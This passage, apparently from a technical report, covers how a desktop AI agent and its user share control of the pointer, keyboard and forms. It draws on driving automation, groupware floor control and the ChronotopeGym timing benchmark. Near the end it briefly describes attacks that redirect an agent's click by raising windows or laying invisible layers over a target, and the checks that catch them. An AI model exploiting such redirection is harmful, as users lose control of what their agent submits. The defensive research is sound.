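The automation responded only to the lane. To see what happened when it was wrong, Griffiths and Gillespie placed objects in the middle of its path, so that drivers had to steer around them while the wheel pulled them back. The drivers worked harder and hit more objects than when steering without help, even though Griffiths and Gillespie had kept the spring soft so that drivers could overpower it.

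Later work at Delft University of Technology addressed the same situation by making the wheel easier to turn away from a collision. When the system detected an object ahead, it reduced the wheel's stiffness around the angle that led straight into the object, and in very urgent cases it pushed the wheel away from that angle. The driver chose whether to go left or right, and the wheel then helped. In a simulator, drivers crashed less often and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner than they did without assistance. However, the system has to detect the object first, so it wouldn't help a driver whose automation has missed the hazard, as happened in the earlier experiment.

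Another project borrowed the idea of loose and tight reins from horse riding. In a flight simulator, the automation normally had most of the authority, like a horse on a loose rein. If the pilot kept up a firm input, the automation switched to a "tight rein" mode, which gave the pilot most of the authority. The switch depended on both the force and the duration of the input, as it does under the UN regulation.

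Abbink and colleagues favour haptic shared control but acknowledge gaps in the research. Most studies compared it with manual steering rather than full automation, and few looked at what happens after months of use, when drivers may come to depend on the guidance. Some drivers also complained of fighting the wheel.

### Why a click has no midpoint

An ordinary mouse has no motor, so an agent cannot push back through it. Software can still combine the two inputs after the user has made theirs, which engineers call blending:

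*u* = *a*·*h* + (1 − *a*)·*m*

The human's input is *h*, the machine's input is *m*, *a* is the human's share of control, from 0 to 1, and *u* is the resulting input that the system carries out. If the driver steers 10 degrees left, the machine steers 4 degrees left, and they have equal shares (*a* = 0.5), the car steers 7 degrees left.

In 2013, the roboticists Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa based a general account of shared control on blending. They had in mind a person steering a robot arm with a clumsy controller. The robot guesses which object the person is reaching for, works out its own movement towards it, and blends that with the person's command. The more confident the robot is in its guess, the larger its share and the smaller *a*. In a simple version, that confidence grows as the hand gets closer to one of the objects. Their user study suggested that the shares should also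 depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is.

Abbink and colleagues criticise a related design for aircraft that adds the automation's commands to the pilot's. A pilot who cannot tell what the automation is contributing will find it hard to know when or how to disagree. The aircraft also responds differently to the same stick movement at different times.

Blending works when a value between the two inputs is a reasonable compromise. A robot hand halfway between two sensible paths to the same cup will usually still reach the cup. Blending fails when the two sides have different goals. If a driver swerves left around a stopped car and the automation swerves equally far to the right, weighting the two inputs equally sends the car straight ahead.

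Clicks nearly always have this problem. Suppose the user aims at a button at *x* = 200 and the agent at one at *x* = 600. With *a* = 0.5, the click lands at

0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 600 = 400,

which neither of them intended. There may be nothing at 400, or there may be a Delete button.

Changing the shares doesn't help. If each button is 80 pixels wide, the click lands on the user's button only when the user's share, *a*, is at least 0.9, and on the agent's only when *a* is at most 0.1. Any value in between misses both. At those extremes, one side effectively decides where the click lands, so it is simpler to let that side click alone. Averaging typed values fails too. If the user types a taxi fare of 84 and the agent types 48, the average is 66, which is wrong if either of them is right.

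### Taking over the speed but not the steering

A driver can also override the automation on one control while it keeps the others. A partial override of this kind was part of the fatal crash in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which led to a jury verdict against Tesla. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida sets out the facts in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

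On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined cruise control, which managed the speed, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. It was a driver assistance system, so McGee was supposed to watch the road throughout. On that kind of road cruise control would go no faster than 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and brought the car to 62 mph (100 km/h). That changed some functions and not others:

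| Function | After McGee pressed the accelerator |
|---|---|
| 45 mph limit | Off until he released the pedal |
| Braking by cruise control | Off, according to an alert on the dashboard |
| Steering | Still on |
| Automatic emergency braking | Did not activate; the two sides dispute whether the pedal had disabled it |

McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but gave no warning. It ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

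The alert that cruise control would not brake had appeared 66 seconds before the crash, nearly two kilometres back at that speed. The next alert, which was only visual, came when Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash, about 46 metres from the point of impact. McGee was probably still looking down or just sitting up then.

McGee accepted that he was responsible for driving, but he testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. The automatic steering may have encouraged that belief, since a car that keeps itself in its lane seems to be driving itself.

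In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that Judge Beth Bloom had refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla has appealed. In September the plaintiffs argued that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November the company was still asking the appeals court to throw out the award (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

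The jury considered more than the accelerator. The plaintiffs also argued that Autopilot should not have been usable on that road and that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. Over three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot.

In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that no other car would have stopped either while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The point about the pedal is reasonable, since drivers have long been able to speed up past their cruise control setting without switching it off, which is useful for overtaking.

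The UN regulation, which is newer than this car and which UNECE wrote for more capable systems, treats the same press differently. Pressing the accelerator or brake beyond a threshold starts a transition demand, so the driver either takes over everything or the car stops. McGee never pushed the pedal more than 20% of the way down, so whether his press would have counted depends on the threshold. If it had counted, the car would have kept warning him in ways he could hear or feel, which matters because he was searching the floor for his phone.

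Drivers can press a pedal hard by mistake. In a 2026 crash that Marquette Law School describes, a Model 3 left a residential street and killed Martha Avila inside her house. A Tesla vice president said the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down and was travelling at 73 mph. Investigators had not yet established what the driver was doing. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may also press it to the floor, so the force of the press can't show whether the driver meant to override the system. That is a good reason for UNECE to let a system ignore input that is about to cause a collision.

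Partial override is easy to create by accident on a desktop. A harness might give up the pointer whenever the user moves the mouse but go on pressing buttons through the accessibility tree. The user would see the pointer respond to the mouse and assume the agent had stopped, while the agent continued towards pressing Submit. Limited overrides can be useful, for example when the user fills in the Notes box and the agent carries on with the receipts. But the harness should then keep the agent from pressing Submit until the user has finished.

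### How far the mouse has to move

On a desktop, the distance the pointer travels and the time it takes can serve the same purpose as force and duration in the UN regulation. The table compares three possible rules for deciding that the user wants control. The numbers in the table and in the calculations after it are illustrative.

| Movement | Low: 3 pixels | Middle: 30 pixels over at least 150 ms | High: 300 pixels over at least 600 ms |
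|---|---|---|---|
| Someone bumps the desk (12 pixels, 80 ms) | Yields | Ignores | Ignores |
| A sleeve catches the mouse (60 pixels, 100 ms) | Yields | Ignores | Ignores |
| The user moves to a wrong amount nearby (40 pixels, 200 ms) | Yields | Yields | Ignores |
| The user rushes to the Stop button (350 pixels, 500 ms) | Yields | Yields | Ignores |
| The user crosses the screen to open a calendar (700 pixels, 800 ms) | Yields | Yields | Yields |

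With the low threshold, the agent yields when someone bumps the desk. With the high threshold, it ignores a user in a hurry, who most needs it to stop, because hurried movements are short. It also yields to a user who only wants to see the calendar. The middle rule works better, but the agent still stops for the user who wants the calendar.

Suppose users make 100 movements while agents are working, and 10 are real attempts to take over. Say the low rule catches all 10 but also stops the agent for the other 90, the middle rule catches 9 and stops the agent needlessly 9 times, and the high rule catches 4 and stops it needlessly once. If a missed attempt loses 30 minutes and a needless stop loses one, as in the stop-key calculation, the total time lost is 90 minutes under the low rule, 39 under the middle one and 181 under the high one.

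If a missed attempt wastes five hours, the time lost is still 90 minutes with the low threshold but rises to 309 minutes with the middle one. The threshold should therefore drop when the agent's next action would be hard to undo. A harness might use 30 pixels while the agent is reading receipts and 3 when it is about to submit the claim.

A harness can also consider whether the user is paying attention. Most harnesses can't track the user's eyes, but they can check whether the agent's window is in front and whether the user has typed or clicked in the last 30 seconds. A 12-pixel jolt is weak evidence that the user wants control if nobody has touched the computer for an hour.

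The harness should yield as soon as the user clicks or presses a key in the agent's window, without applying a distance threshold. For pointer movement, pixels are only a rough measure of how far the hand moved, because the same motion covers more pixels at a faster pointer setting. Users should therefore be able to adjust the threshold.

In the expense-form example, an agent that followed the UN regulation's approach would cancel its click on Submit and hand over the whole form if the movement at second 4 passed the threshold. Otherwise, it would click Submit at second 6.

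The middle rule needs 150 milliseconds to recognise a real movement, which is easily fast enough when the user starts at second 4. If they start at second 5.9, the harness recognises the attempt at 6.05, just after the click. The harness can avoid this by deferring at the first pixel of movement and yielding only once the movement passes the threshold. If the movement stops short of the threshold, as when someone bumps the desk, the agent takes a new screenshot and continues, which delays it by a few seconds instead of a minute.

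### Telling the user's movements from the agent's

All of these rules work only if the harness can distinguish the user's pointer movements from the agent's. Suppose the agent moves the pointer 400 pixels from the Amount field to Submit over a fifth of a second, to look natural to the website. A harness that tracks only the pointer's position would count this as a deliberate human movement under the middle rule, and the agent would yield in response to its own movement.

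The harness could ignore all input for a moment after each of the agent's own actions, but it would then miss the user's input too. If it types "184.50" with 50 milliseconds between keystrokes and ignores input for 200 milliseconds after each one, it misses any user input from the first digit until 450 milliseconds later. A user who sees the wrong amount appear may press a key to stop it during that time.

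Comparing the pointer's position with where the harness last sent it works better. If the harness has just sent the pointer to *x* = 600 and finds it at 588, something else moved it by 12 pixels. This only works for the pointer, and the harness has to check often enough to notice the difference.

The most reliable way to tell the agent's input from the user's is to label the agent's events. Windows marks input that a program has generated and lets the program attach its own value to each event. The harness should ignore only the events that carry its value, because Windows may also mark input from remote-control software and from accessibility tools that turn speech or eye movements into clicks. If the harness ignored all program-generated input, people who rely on these tools couldn't stop the agent with the pointer.

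## When several people share one computer

A harness that labels the agent's events can distinguish the agent's pointer movements from a person's, but it still needs a rule for whose movements count. Software designers first wrote such rules for people, when they began in the 1980s to let colleagues in different places work in the same program. They called the rules **floor control**, after the speaker who "has the floor" in a debate.

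### Who has the floor

GroupLab's *Share* shows three people in different places using the text editor emacs together, through a system that Saul Greenberg's research group at the University of Calgary built in the late 1980s. Each person saw the editor on their own screen, but an ordinary editor is designed for one user and treats all typing as coming from the same person. Without a rule for taking turns, if one person typed "hotel" while another typed "48", the result might have been "h4ot8el".

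Designers have used these rules, among others:

| Rule | How the floor changes hands | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Free for all | Nobody holds it, and everyone's input goes through | Inputs get mixed up |
| Explicit release | The holder gives it up | A holder who forgets blocks everyone |
| First come, first served | People queue, and the next in line gets it | An urgent request waits its turn |
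| Round robin | It passes in a fixed order | It reaches people who have nothing to add |
| Grabbing | Anyone takes it at any time | The holder can lose it in the middle of a word |
| Pause detection | It becomes free when the holder stops typing | Someone who is thinking seems to have finished |
| Chair | One person decides who gets it | The chair has to keep watching |

In *Personalisable groupware*, Greenberg (1991) argued that software for groups runs into trouble when it treats all people and all groups alike. His system, Share, offered several floor control methods and kept them separate from the part that copied the screen, so each group could choose. In *Flexible Collaboration Transparency*, Begole (1998) reported a controlled study of application sharing that still found usability problems, particularly with floor control.

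Explicit release is clearly worse than grabbing when a user shares an interface with an agent, because the user has to wait for the agent to release the floor, and the agent may be in the middle of a model call. Claude Code's lock uses explicit release, but only between agents. Grabbing would be rude in a meeting, but an agent loses only time. In the expense-form example, if moving the mouse grabbed the floor, the user's movement at second 4 would cancel the agent's click on Submit. Under explicit release, the agent would keep the floor and click at second 6.

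### Locking first or repairing afterwards

Floor control locks a whole program, which is more than people need if one of them is editing the first paragraph and another the last. Designers can lock only the paragraph each person is editing, or they can use no locks and repair conflicts when they occur.

Ellis and Gibbs, in *Concurrency Control in Groupware Systems*, proposed letting each user change the text directly, without obtaining a lock, while the software adjusts the changes that arrive from others. Suppose Ann and Ben are both editing the line "Taxi to hotel". Ann inserts "Late " at the start, while Ben inserts "airport " before "hotel", at position 8 (counting from 0). When Ben's change reaches Ann's computer, her line is already five characters longer, so position 8 falls inside "Taxi". Her computer therefore adds 5 and inserts "airport " at position 13. Both people end up with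 "Late Taxi to airport hotel".

To reconcile changes by shifting their positions, the software must be able to interpret each change, and some changes are impossible to reconcile. If Ann changes a fare to 84 and Ben changes the same fare to 58, shifting positions does not help.

In 1994 Greenberg and David Marwood compared locking and repair by their effect on the person at the screen. The differences are greatest on a slow network. Suppose it takes one second to find out whether a lock is available:

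- With non-optimistic locking, the user clicks on a field and waits a second before typing. Nobody loses any work, but every edit starts with a delay.
- With semi-optimistic locking, the user can start typing at once but cannot finish the edit and move on until the lock arrives. If someone else has the lock, the user loses about a second of typing.
- With fully optimistic locking, the user types and moves on without waiting. If someone else has the lock, the first field jumps back to its old value while the user is already working on another one.

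An agent resembles a colleague on a very slow network, since six seconds or more can pass between its screenshot and its click. If it locked the Amount field for that long, a user who wanted to correct the amount would have to wait. A better design lets the user type at any time and has the harness discard the agent's entry if the field has changed since the screenshot. The agent then needs another model call, but the user can keep working.

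Submitting is different because the harness can't undo it. The harness could briefly hold the user's input while it compares the form with the version the user approved and then clicks. This should take a fraction of a second because the comparison doesn't require a model call. Holding the input would not stop someone from changing the same claim in another browser.

### Giving control or taking it

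In *The Effect of Turn-Taking Protocols on Children's Learning in Mouse-Driven Collaborative Environments* (1997), Inkpen, McGrenere and colleagues tested whether the rule for passing control changes how people work. They recruited 126 girls and 126 boys aged nine to twelve from four schools in Vancouver and paired each child with a classmate of the same gender. Each pair spent 25 minutes on *The Incredible Machine*, a puzzle game in which players build contraptions to do things like burst three balloons. One to three days later, each child played alone for 25 minutes.

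Some pairs shared one mouse and passed it by hand. The others had a mouse each, but the game had only one cursor, and a large arrow on a second screen showed whose mouse was active. In the "give" condition, only the child in control could pass the cursor on, by pressing the right mouse button. In the "take" condition, the other child could take the cursor at any time by pressing that button.

| Condition | Girls: share of time in control | Girls: exchanges | Boys: share of time in control | Boys: exchanges |
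|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared mouse | 30% / 70% | 13 | 24% / 76% | 18 |
| Two mice, give | 33% / 67% | 25 | 33% / 67% | 22 |
| Two mice, take | 30% / 70% | 29 | 38% / 62% | 46 |

When boys could take control from their partners, it changed hands about every 33 seconds, compared with every 83 seconds when they shared one mouse, and they divided the time most equally. When they shared one mouse or gave control to each other, the boy who had been in control for longer solved more puzzles in the later session than his partner, but when they could take control, both partners did about equally well.

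Across all the boys, the correlation between time in control and puzzles solved alone was 0.30, so time in control accounts for about 9% of the variation. This does not prove that holding the mouse helped boys learn, because boys who were better at the puzzles may have kept the mouse longer.

For girls, the rule made no significant difference to how they divided the time, and the time a girl spent in control did not predict how well she did alone. Girls exchanged control about twice as often with two mice as with one, and they did best in the give condition. The researchers noticed that girls sometimes passed control to a partner who had not asked for it, which encouraged her to share ideas she might have kept to herself. In an earlier experiment, Inkpen, Booth and colleagues (*Give and Take*, 1995) also found that girls solved the most puzzles with giving, and boys with taking.

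Each child in the 1997 experiment played for only two class periods, and their habits might have changed with practice.

An agent doesn't need a fair share of the mouse, so the equal split is not a reason to prefer taking. The number of exchanges is more relevant. Boys exchanged control 22 times when they needed their partner to give it up and 46 times when they could take it. A user who needs an agent to give up control would probably step in less often, including when the agent is about to make a mistake.

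But the two rules can work together if the user can take control at any time and the agent can only hand it over. An agent could hand over a draft claim before the user thinks to check it, like the girls who passed the cursor without being asked. A new employee who only watches an agent fill in claims may also learn less about the expense system, although a weak correlation among boys playing a puzzle game is little evidence for that.

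### A pointer for each person

In *Towards Seamless Support of Natural Collaborative Interactions*, Scott, Shoemaker and Inkpen later gave each child a cursor as well as a mouse, and the children used them to work at the same time. Ordinary programs did not allow simultaneous work. Peter Hutterer, then a researcher at the University of South Australia, tried to make it possible across a whole desktop by changing the X Window System, the software that draws windows and routes input on many Linux computers.

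Hutterer and Thomas (2007), in *Groupware Support in the Windowing System*, presented Multi-Pointer X as the first windowing system with built-in support for several users at one display. Each person has their own pointer and keyboard focus. According to Hutterer and Thomas (2008), in *Enabling Co-located Ad-hoc Collaboration on Shared Displays*, people can add or remove pointers and keyboards at any time, and existing programs still work. In May 2008, Hutterer announced in *Multi-pointer X is coming* that the code had become part of the main X server.

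Corbet (2008), in *LCA*, a report on one of Hutterer's talks, describes a demonstration in which two pointers moved independently and it was possible to type into two windows at once. The remaining trouble was inside the programs, whose developers had assumed a single pointer:

- **Highlighted buttons.** Programs often light up a button when a pointer moves over it. If two pointers were on the button and one left, the button went dark and ignored the other. Hutterer changed the server to report only the first arrival and the last departure.
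- **Clicks during a drag.** If one person clicked while another was dragging something in the file manager Nautilus, the program froze. The server now withholds everyone else's clicks from a program until the drag ends.
- **The pointer's position.** Programs sometimes ask the server where "the pointer" is. In a later post by Hutterer, *XI2 Recipes, Part 6* (2009), about a quarter of the requests and replies between programs and the server are ambiguous in this way when there are several pointers. The server therefore assigns one pointer to each program and always answers for that one.

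The workaround for drags brings back floor control within a single program, since whoever is dragging has control until they let go. An open menu can have the same effect, because a program usually claims one pointer while its menu is open.

Some conflicts remained unsolved. Hutterer's slides, *MPX* (2007), list copying and pasting with several users among the things still to think about. Corbet points out that the window manager could not tell which user a new window belonged to, so it might open one person's window in front of another. According to ArchWiki's *Multi-pointer X*, programs without special support still treat all input as coming from one person. As of 2020, keyboard focus in one window manager easily jumped between applications when it followed the pointer. Agents with their own cursor on the Mac run into the same limit when they work in the same application as the user.

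*Support for multiple independent mouse cursors* (Hutterer, 2006) also describes access lists for individual windows that would let five people use a program but only one of them press Save. A harness could reserve Submit for the user in the same way, so that a badly timed click by the agent could not submit the claim.

### Why politeness was not enough

Designers of software for people in the same room often left the remaining conflicts to good manners. Morris, Ryall and colleagues (2004), in *Beyond Social Protocols*, found that this did not work well even for groups of two to four people around a touch-sensitive table measuring 80 or 107 cm diagonally. In a program for arranging word tiles into poems, one person switched the set of tiles while others were still writing. People also took words from each other's poems and reached into each other's areas instead of asking. Another program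 had a button that turned every document on the table to face the person who pressed it, and people often pressed it while someone else was reading.

Morris and colleagues give no counts, so it is unclear how often this happened. But the groups were small and everyone could see the whole table, conditions that favor politeness. Greenberg and Marwood had already explained that manners sometimes fail because people cause conflicts by accident or confusion, do not foresee the side effects of their actions, and interrupt each other or struggle for power.

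Morris and colleagues proposed rules that the software could enforce. For changes that affect the whole table, it could wait until nobody is touching anything, or let everyone vote. If two people want the same document, it could make a copy, ask the owner, or tear the document in two so that they have to talk to each other. They recommended including at least one rule that lets owners share a document and one that determines what happens when somebody tries to take it. They built prototypes of these rules but did not report testing which worked best.

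One of the rules, rank, is awkward among colleagues but natural between a user and an agent. A person of higher rank can take documents from people of lower rank, and can make changes that affect everyone even while those people are holding documents. An agent should have the lowest rank, so that it could sign out of an account or restart a program only if the user was not working there. Copying is also useful when the agent is revising a letter, but copying an expense claim could lead to two payments.

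An agent would not take part in a power struggle, because the harness can make it yield every time. Users can also interrupt it as often as they like without worrying about offending it. Accidents and side effects are harder to prevent. If the agent re-sorts a list while the user is reading it, the user loses their place even if the agent then yields.

People at a table can also see a hand reaching for a document and say "hang on, I'm still using that". A harness that receives only input events and screenshots detects neither the gesture nor the remark, and the user cannot see which button the agent is about to click. The harness could partly make up for this by highlighting a button such as Submit for a second or two before clicking it, which would give the user time to object.

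## When the screen changes while the agent is deciding: ChronotopeGym

Highlighting a button for a second or two before clicking it gives the user time to object, but it also gives the screen more time to change. The OpenGCUA researchers pointed out that on a computer someone is using, windows open and move while the model is still computing. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, examine at what point such a change makes a correct action wrong. They built ChronotopeGym, a set of test tasks in which the screen keeps changing while the agent decides what to do, and Chronotope, a harness that can correct an action before sending it.

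### The four events behind one click

Chen and Wang break every action into four events and give each a letter:

- **E, environment change:** something relevant to the task changes on the screen.
- **O, observation:** a screenshot reaches the harness, which can now detect the change.
- **D, decision:** the harness fixes the action and can no longer alter it.
- **A, action receipt:** the application receives the click or keystroke.

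In the expense-form example, O falls at second 0, and D and A both fall at about second 6.

Developers usually measure only the total delay from screenshot to click, so they can miss why a click failed. Chen and Wang describe two runs in which an agent had to click a notification before it disappeared. Both clicks arrived 400 milliseconds after the observation and failed. In one run, the notification disappeared after the harness had finalized the click, so only faster delivery would have helped. In the other, it disappeared before the decision was final, but the latest screenshot still showed it, so the harness needed a newer screenshot.

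They distinguish four kinds of failure. Their own examples come from the test tasks, but a user working on an expense claim could cause each of them:

- **Missed:** the evidence disappears before the agent observes it. For example, a warning that meals need a receipt pops up, and the user closes it out of habit between two of the agent's screenshots.
- **Stale:** newer evidence arrives in time, but the agent acts on older evidence. The user corrects the taxi fare from 48 to 84 while the model is adding up the claim. The harness already has a screenshot with 84 on it, but the agent enters a total based on 48.
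- **Invalidated:** the action is right when the harness fixes it and wrong when it arrives. The user scrolls the page just after the harness has sent a click on "Save draft", and the click lands on "Delete".
- **Late:** the action arrives after its opportunity has closed. The user asks the agent to add the hotel bill, gets impatient and submits the claim without it. The form no longer accepts changes when the agent's entry arrives.

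"Stale" is narrower here than in its usual sense, which would also cover invalidated and late actions.

Each failure needs a different fix. To avoid missing evidence, the harness must keep observing the screen while the model thinks. To avoid stale actions, it must let a new screenshot change the action being prepared, as well as the next one. The fix for invalidated actions is a shorter gap between D and A, and the fix for late actions is a faster response overall.

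### Stopping the clock and letting it run

ChronotopeGym has five tasks:

| Task | What the agent must do | What changes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearing Notification | Click a temporary button | The button disappears |
| Moving Balloon | Click a balloon | The balloon moves |
| Expiring Authenticator Code | Type a four-digit code | A new code replaces it |
| Displaced Button | Click Continue | A banner pushes the button down |
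| Reversing Trading Signal | Buy, sell or wait, following a fixed rule | The signal switches from buy to sell |

Chen and Wang ran the tasks under three conditions. In Paused, the task stands still while the agent thinks. In Live, the task keeps moving, and the action must be right when the application receives it. In Replay, the agent gets the same changing screenshots as in Live, at the same times, but its answer stays valid until it acts. If an agent succeeds in Replay but fails in Live, it failed because the task moved on, not because the changing screenshots confused it.

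Each experiment had 100 trials, and an agent qualified for the timing tests only if it could do the task in Paused. With Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the agent clicked the notification in every Paused and Replay trial but in none of the Live trials. It took 5.3 seconds to respond, and the notification lasted only 4 seconds.

On Moving Balloon and Reversing Trading Signal, the agent again fell from 100% in Paused and Replay to 0% in Live. Its actions met the deadline, so slowness alone does not explain these results. The balloon had drifted away from where the agent clicked, and the trading signal had reversed after two seconds. Another agent, which used one model to plan and another to find targets on the screen, fell from 96% in Replay to 29% in Live. Chen and Wang do not name the task for this result, so it is hard to tell which kind of failure was responsible.

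They then tested how much a fresher screenshot helps on its own. In the balloon task, they kept the model call, the moment of decision and the arrival of the click the same, and changed only which screenshot supplied the click position. Aiming at the balloon's latest position before the decision, instead of its original position, raised success from 0% to 100% at balloon speeds of 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second.

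UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller model, gained less. At 8 pixels per second, a fresh position raised its success from 0 to 69 out of 100 trials, but the model still failed in the other 31.

### Keep the action, update it or decide again

Chronotope applies this finding to every action:

1. The harness keeps collecting screenshots while the model works out an action.
2. When the model proposes one, the harness checks both the operation (click the balloon) and its details (where to click) against the newest screenshot.
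3. If both are still right, it keeps the action.
4. If only a detail is out of date, it updates that detail without calling the model again. It can also leave a detail blank until just before the decision.
5. If the operation itself is no longer right, it discards the action and asks the model to decide again.
6. Once the action passes, the harness fixes it and sends it.

Asking the model again whenever anything changed often made results worse. The table gives the number of successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

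| Change | Keep | Decide again | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once, then stays | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| New code replaces the old one once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moves the button once | 0 | not reported | 100 |

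When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the original click would have hit it, but asking the model again took so long that the new click missed. The extra call added up to 6.1 seconds, while an update took a median of 1.2 milliseconds. Asking again worked well only when the screen changed once and then stayed still. Updating cannot help when a trading signal reverses, because it can correct where the agent clicks but not its decision to buy.

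These tests do not include a person. Chen and Wang script when and how the environment changes. Unlike a drifting balloon, a user may move a window to avoid a click, so the remedies need some adjustment for a shared desktop.

Suppose the user drags the browser 300 pixels to the right while the agent is about to click the Amount field. The harness should change the click from *x* = 500 to *x* = 800. It can get the window's new position from the operating system without calling the model. The Submit button needs more care, because if the harness always followed it, a user could not prevent the click by moving the window, just as a user could not stop the agent with the Nagoya fault by scrolling. If the window has moved, the agent should ask the user before making a click that is hard to reverse.

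If the user closes the window, the click no longer has a target, and clicking at the original position would hit whatever was behind the window, so the agent has to decide again. The harness should also tell the model that the user closed the window, because otherwise the model may reopen it. The user may have closed it to stop the agent, so the agent should ask before reopening it.

The hardest case is when the user has begun the same task. Suppose the agent is about to enter 310 in the Hotel field, where the user has just typed "31". The field hasn't moved, so a harness that checks only positions would keep the action and type over the user's entry. The agent should wait until the user stops typing, take a new screenshot and decide again, much as groupware repairs a conflict instead of locking the field beforehand. It may find that the user has filled in the hotel but not the taxi, or that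 the user is filling in the whole form and no longer needs help.

A harness could tell these cases apart only if someone had written the necessary checks. Chen and Wang acknowledge that their updates are specific to each task. They suggest that another model could work out what to preserve, but that would add cost and delay.

NightWatch, the monitoring software from the colour-matching example, is more general. A small model monitors the screen and answers up to 16 fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the agent's target is still there. Simple thresholds determine whether NightWatch interrupts the main model, discards its action or takes a new screenshot. Su and colleagues tested it on 100 desktop tasks, running each task three times. The share of steps with a stale action fell from 17.4% to 8.3%, while the success rate stayed about the same, at 68.0% compared with 66.3%.

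NightWatch discards an outdated click instead of moving it to the target's new position, then has the main model start again, so it cannot keep up when the screen changes faster than the model can answer. It would probably fail on a steadily moving balloon, but not when a user moves one window and leaves it there.

In the expense-form example, Chronotope's rule would keep the click on Submit at second 6 unless the other window covered the button, because moving the mouse or typing elsewhere doesn't change the form. The harness would have confirmed that the click was still accurate, but not that the user still wanted it, so it would also need one of the rules for recognising a takeover.

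### How much a shorter delay helps

Chronotope also responds faster than Agent S3, an existing agent framework. Over 100 paired Live trials with the same 27B model, it cut the end-to-end delay by 85.5%, mostly by having the model write less. Agent S3 spent about half its time on written checks, analysis and planning, and made separate model calls to find targets on the screen. With an 8-second deadline, Chronotope succeeded every time and Agent S3 never did. With 16 seconds, Agent S3 succeeded 88% of the time.

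A simple formula gives a rough idea of what such a saving would mean on a shared desktop. If relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate *r*, the chance of at least one during a delay *d* is

1 − *e*^(−*rd*).

The term *e*^(−*rd*) is the chance that nothing changes. Suppose a relevant change happens every 20 seconds on average, so *r* is 0.05 per second. This rate is only an illustration, because none of these studies measured how often users change something that matters to an agent.

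| Delay | Chance of a relevant change |
|---|---|
| 13.23 seconds, the longest in the OSWorld measurement | 48% |
| 6 seconds, as in the expense-form example | 26% |
| 3.18 seconds, the shortest in the OSWorld measurement | 15% |
| 0.87 seconds, which is 6 seconds cut by 85.5% | 4% |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.5% |

The two OSWorld delays come from the ten tasks in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*. The 0.87-second figure is based on the assumption that the agent in the example would speed up as much as Chronotope did over Agent S3. An agent that already makes one short model call per step would speed up less.

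Even a fast agent will probably have the screen change during a delay at some point in a long task. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one such change is 99.8% at 6 seconds per step and 58% at 0.87 seconds per step.

Users also make changes in bursts. A user may read email for ten minutes and then correct three fields in 15 seconds. During those 15 seconds, the user makes one change every 5 seconds on average, and the chance of a change during a 6-second delay rises to 70%. The harness can detect these bursts because the user is typing or clicking in the form, and it should defer during them, however fast the model is.

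### Checking again just before the click

The harness can remove most of the risk without a faster model by checking the screen again immediately before it acts. If that check comes 0.1 seconds before the click, the last row of the table applies.

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* tests a check of this kind. The check compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target, then the rest of the screen, with the screenshot the model used, and looks for suspicious new windows. If anything differs too much, the harness cancels the action. The check takes less than 0.1 seconds. It stopped all 180 attacks in which a program opened a new window or raised one over the target, and gave no false alarms in 30 harmless trials.

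But those 30 trials did not include a user. The check cancels a click if more than 0.2% of the rest of the screen changes. On a display of 1920 by 1080 pixels, that is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide. A user scrolling through email beside the agent's window would exceed this limit with nearly every scroll, and the agent might never get to click. Comparing only the agent's own window would make more sense.

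Even without a user, the check can be too sensitive. Su and colleagues tried it on 49 web tasks with constantly changing pages, such as live dashboards. With the larger of their two models, success fell from 39.5% to 33.3%, because comparing pixels does not distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that affects the click. NightWatch reached 44.2% on the same tasks.

A pixel check also misses any change that isn't visible on screen. It stopped only one of 45 attacks that put an invisible layer over a web page, and that one by chance. A user can unintentionally cause the same problem by changing the currency at the top of a long form while the agent is looking at the bottom.

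A check that reads the structure of the page can detect such a change. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on pages that changed while the model was thinking, and each failed on at least one type of change. Agents that clicked at screen coordinates hit whatever had moved into that place, while those that identified the button could still find it after it moved. If the button was gone, their action usually failed without clicking anything else.

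Identifying the button does not help when the information around it changes. In one task, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The price rose from $500 to $700 during the delay, but the Buy button stayed the same. Similarly, the Submit button looks the same after the user corrects a taxi fare.

Jiang and colleagues therefore record changes to the page's elements, text and layout while the model is working. If they find any changes just before the action, they cancel the action and alert the user. A gap of about a tenth of a second remains between the check and the click. Cancelling after every change would be a nuisance on a page with rotating advertisements, but before Submit, a needless cancellation only means one more look at the form.

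### When a pause arrives too late

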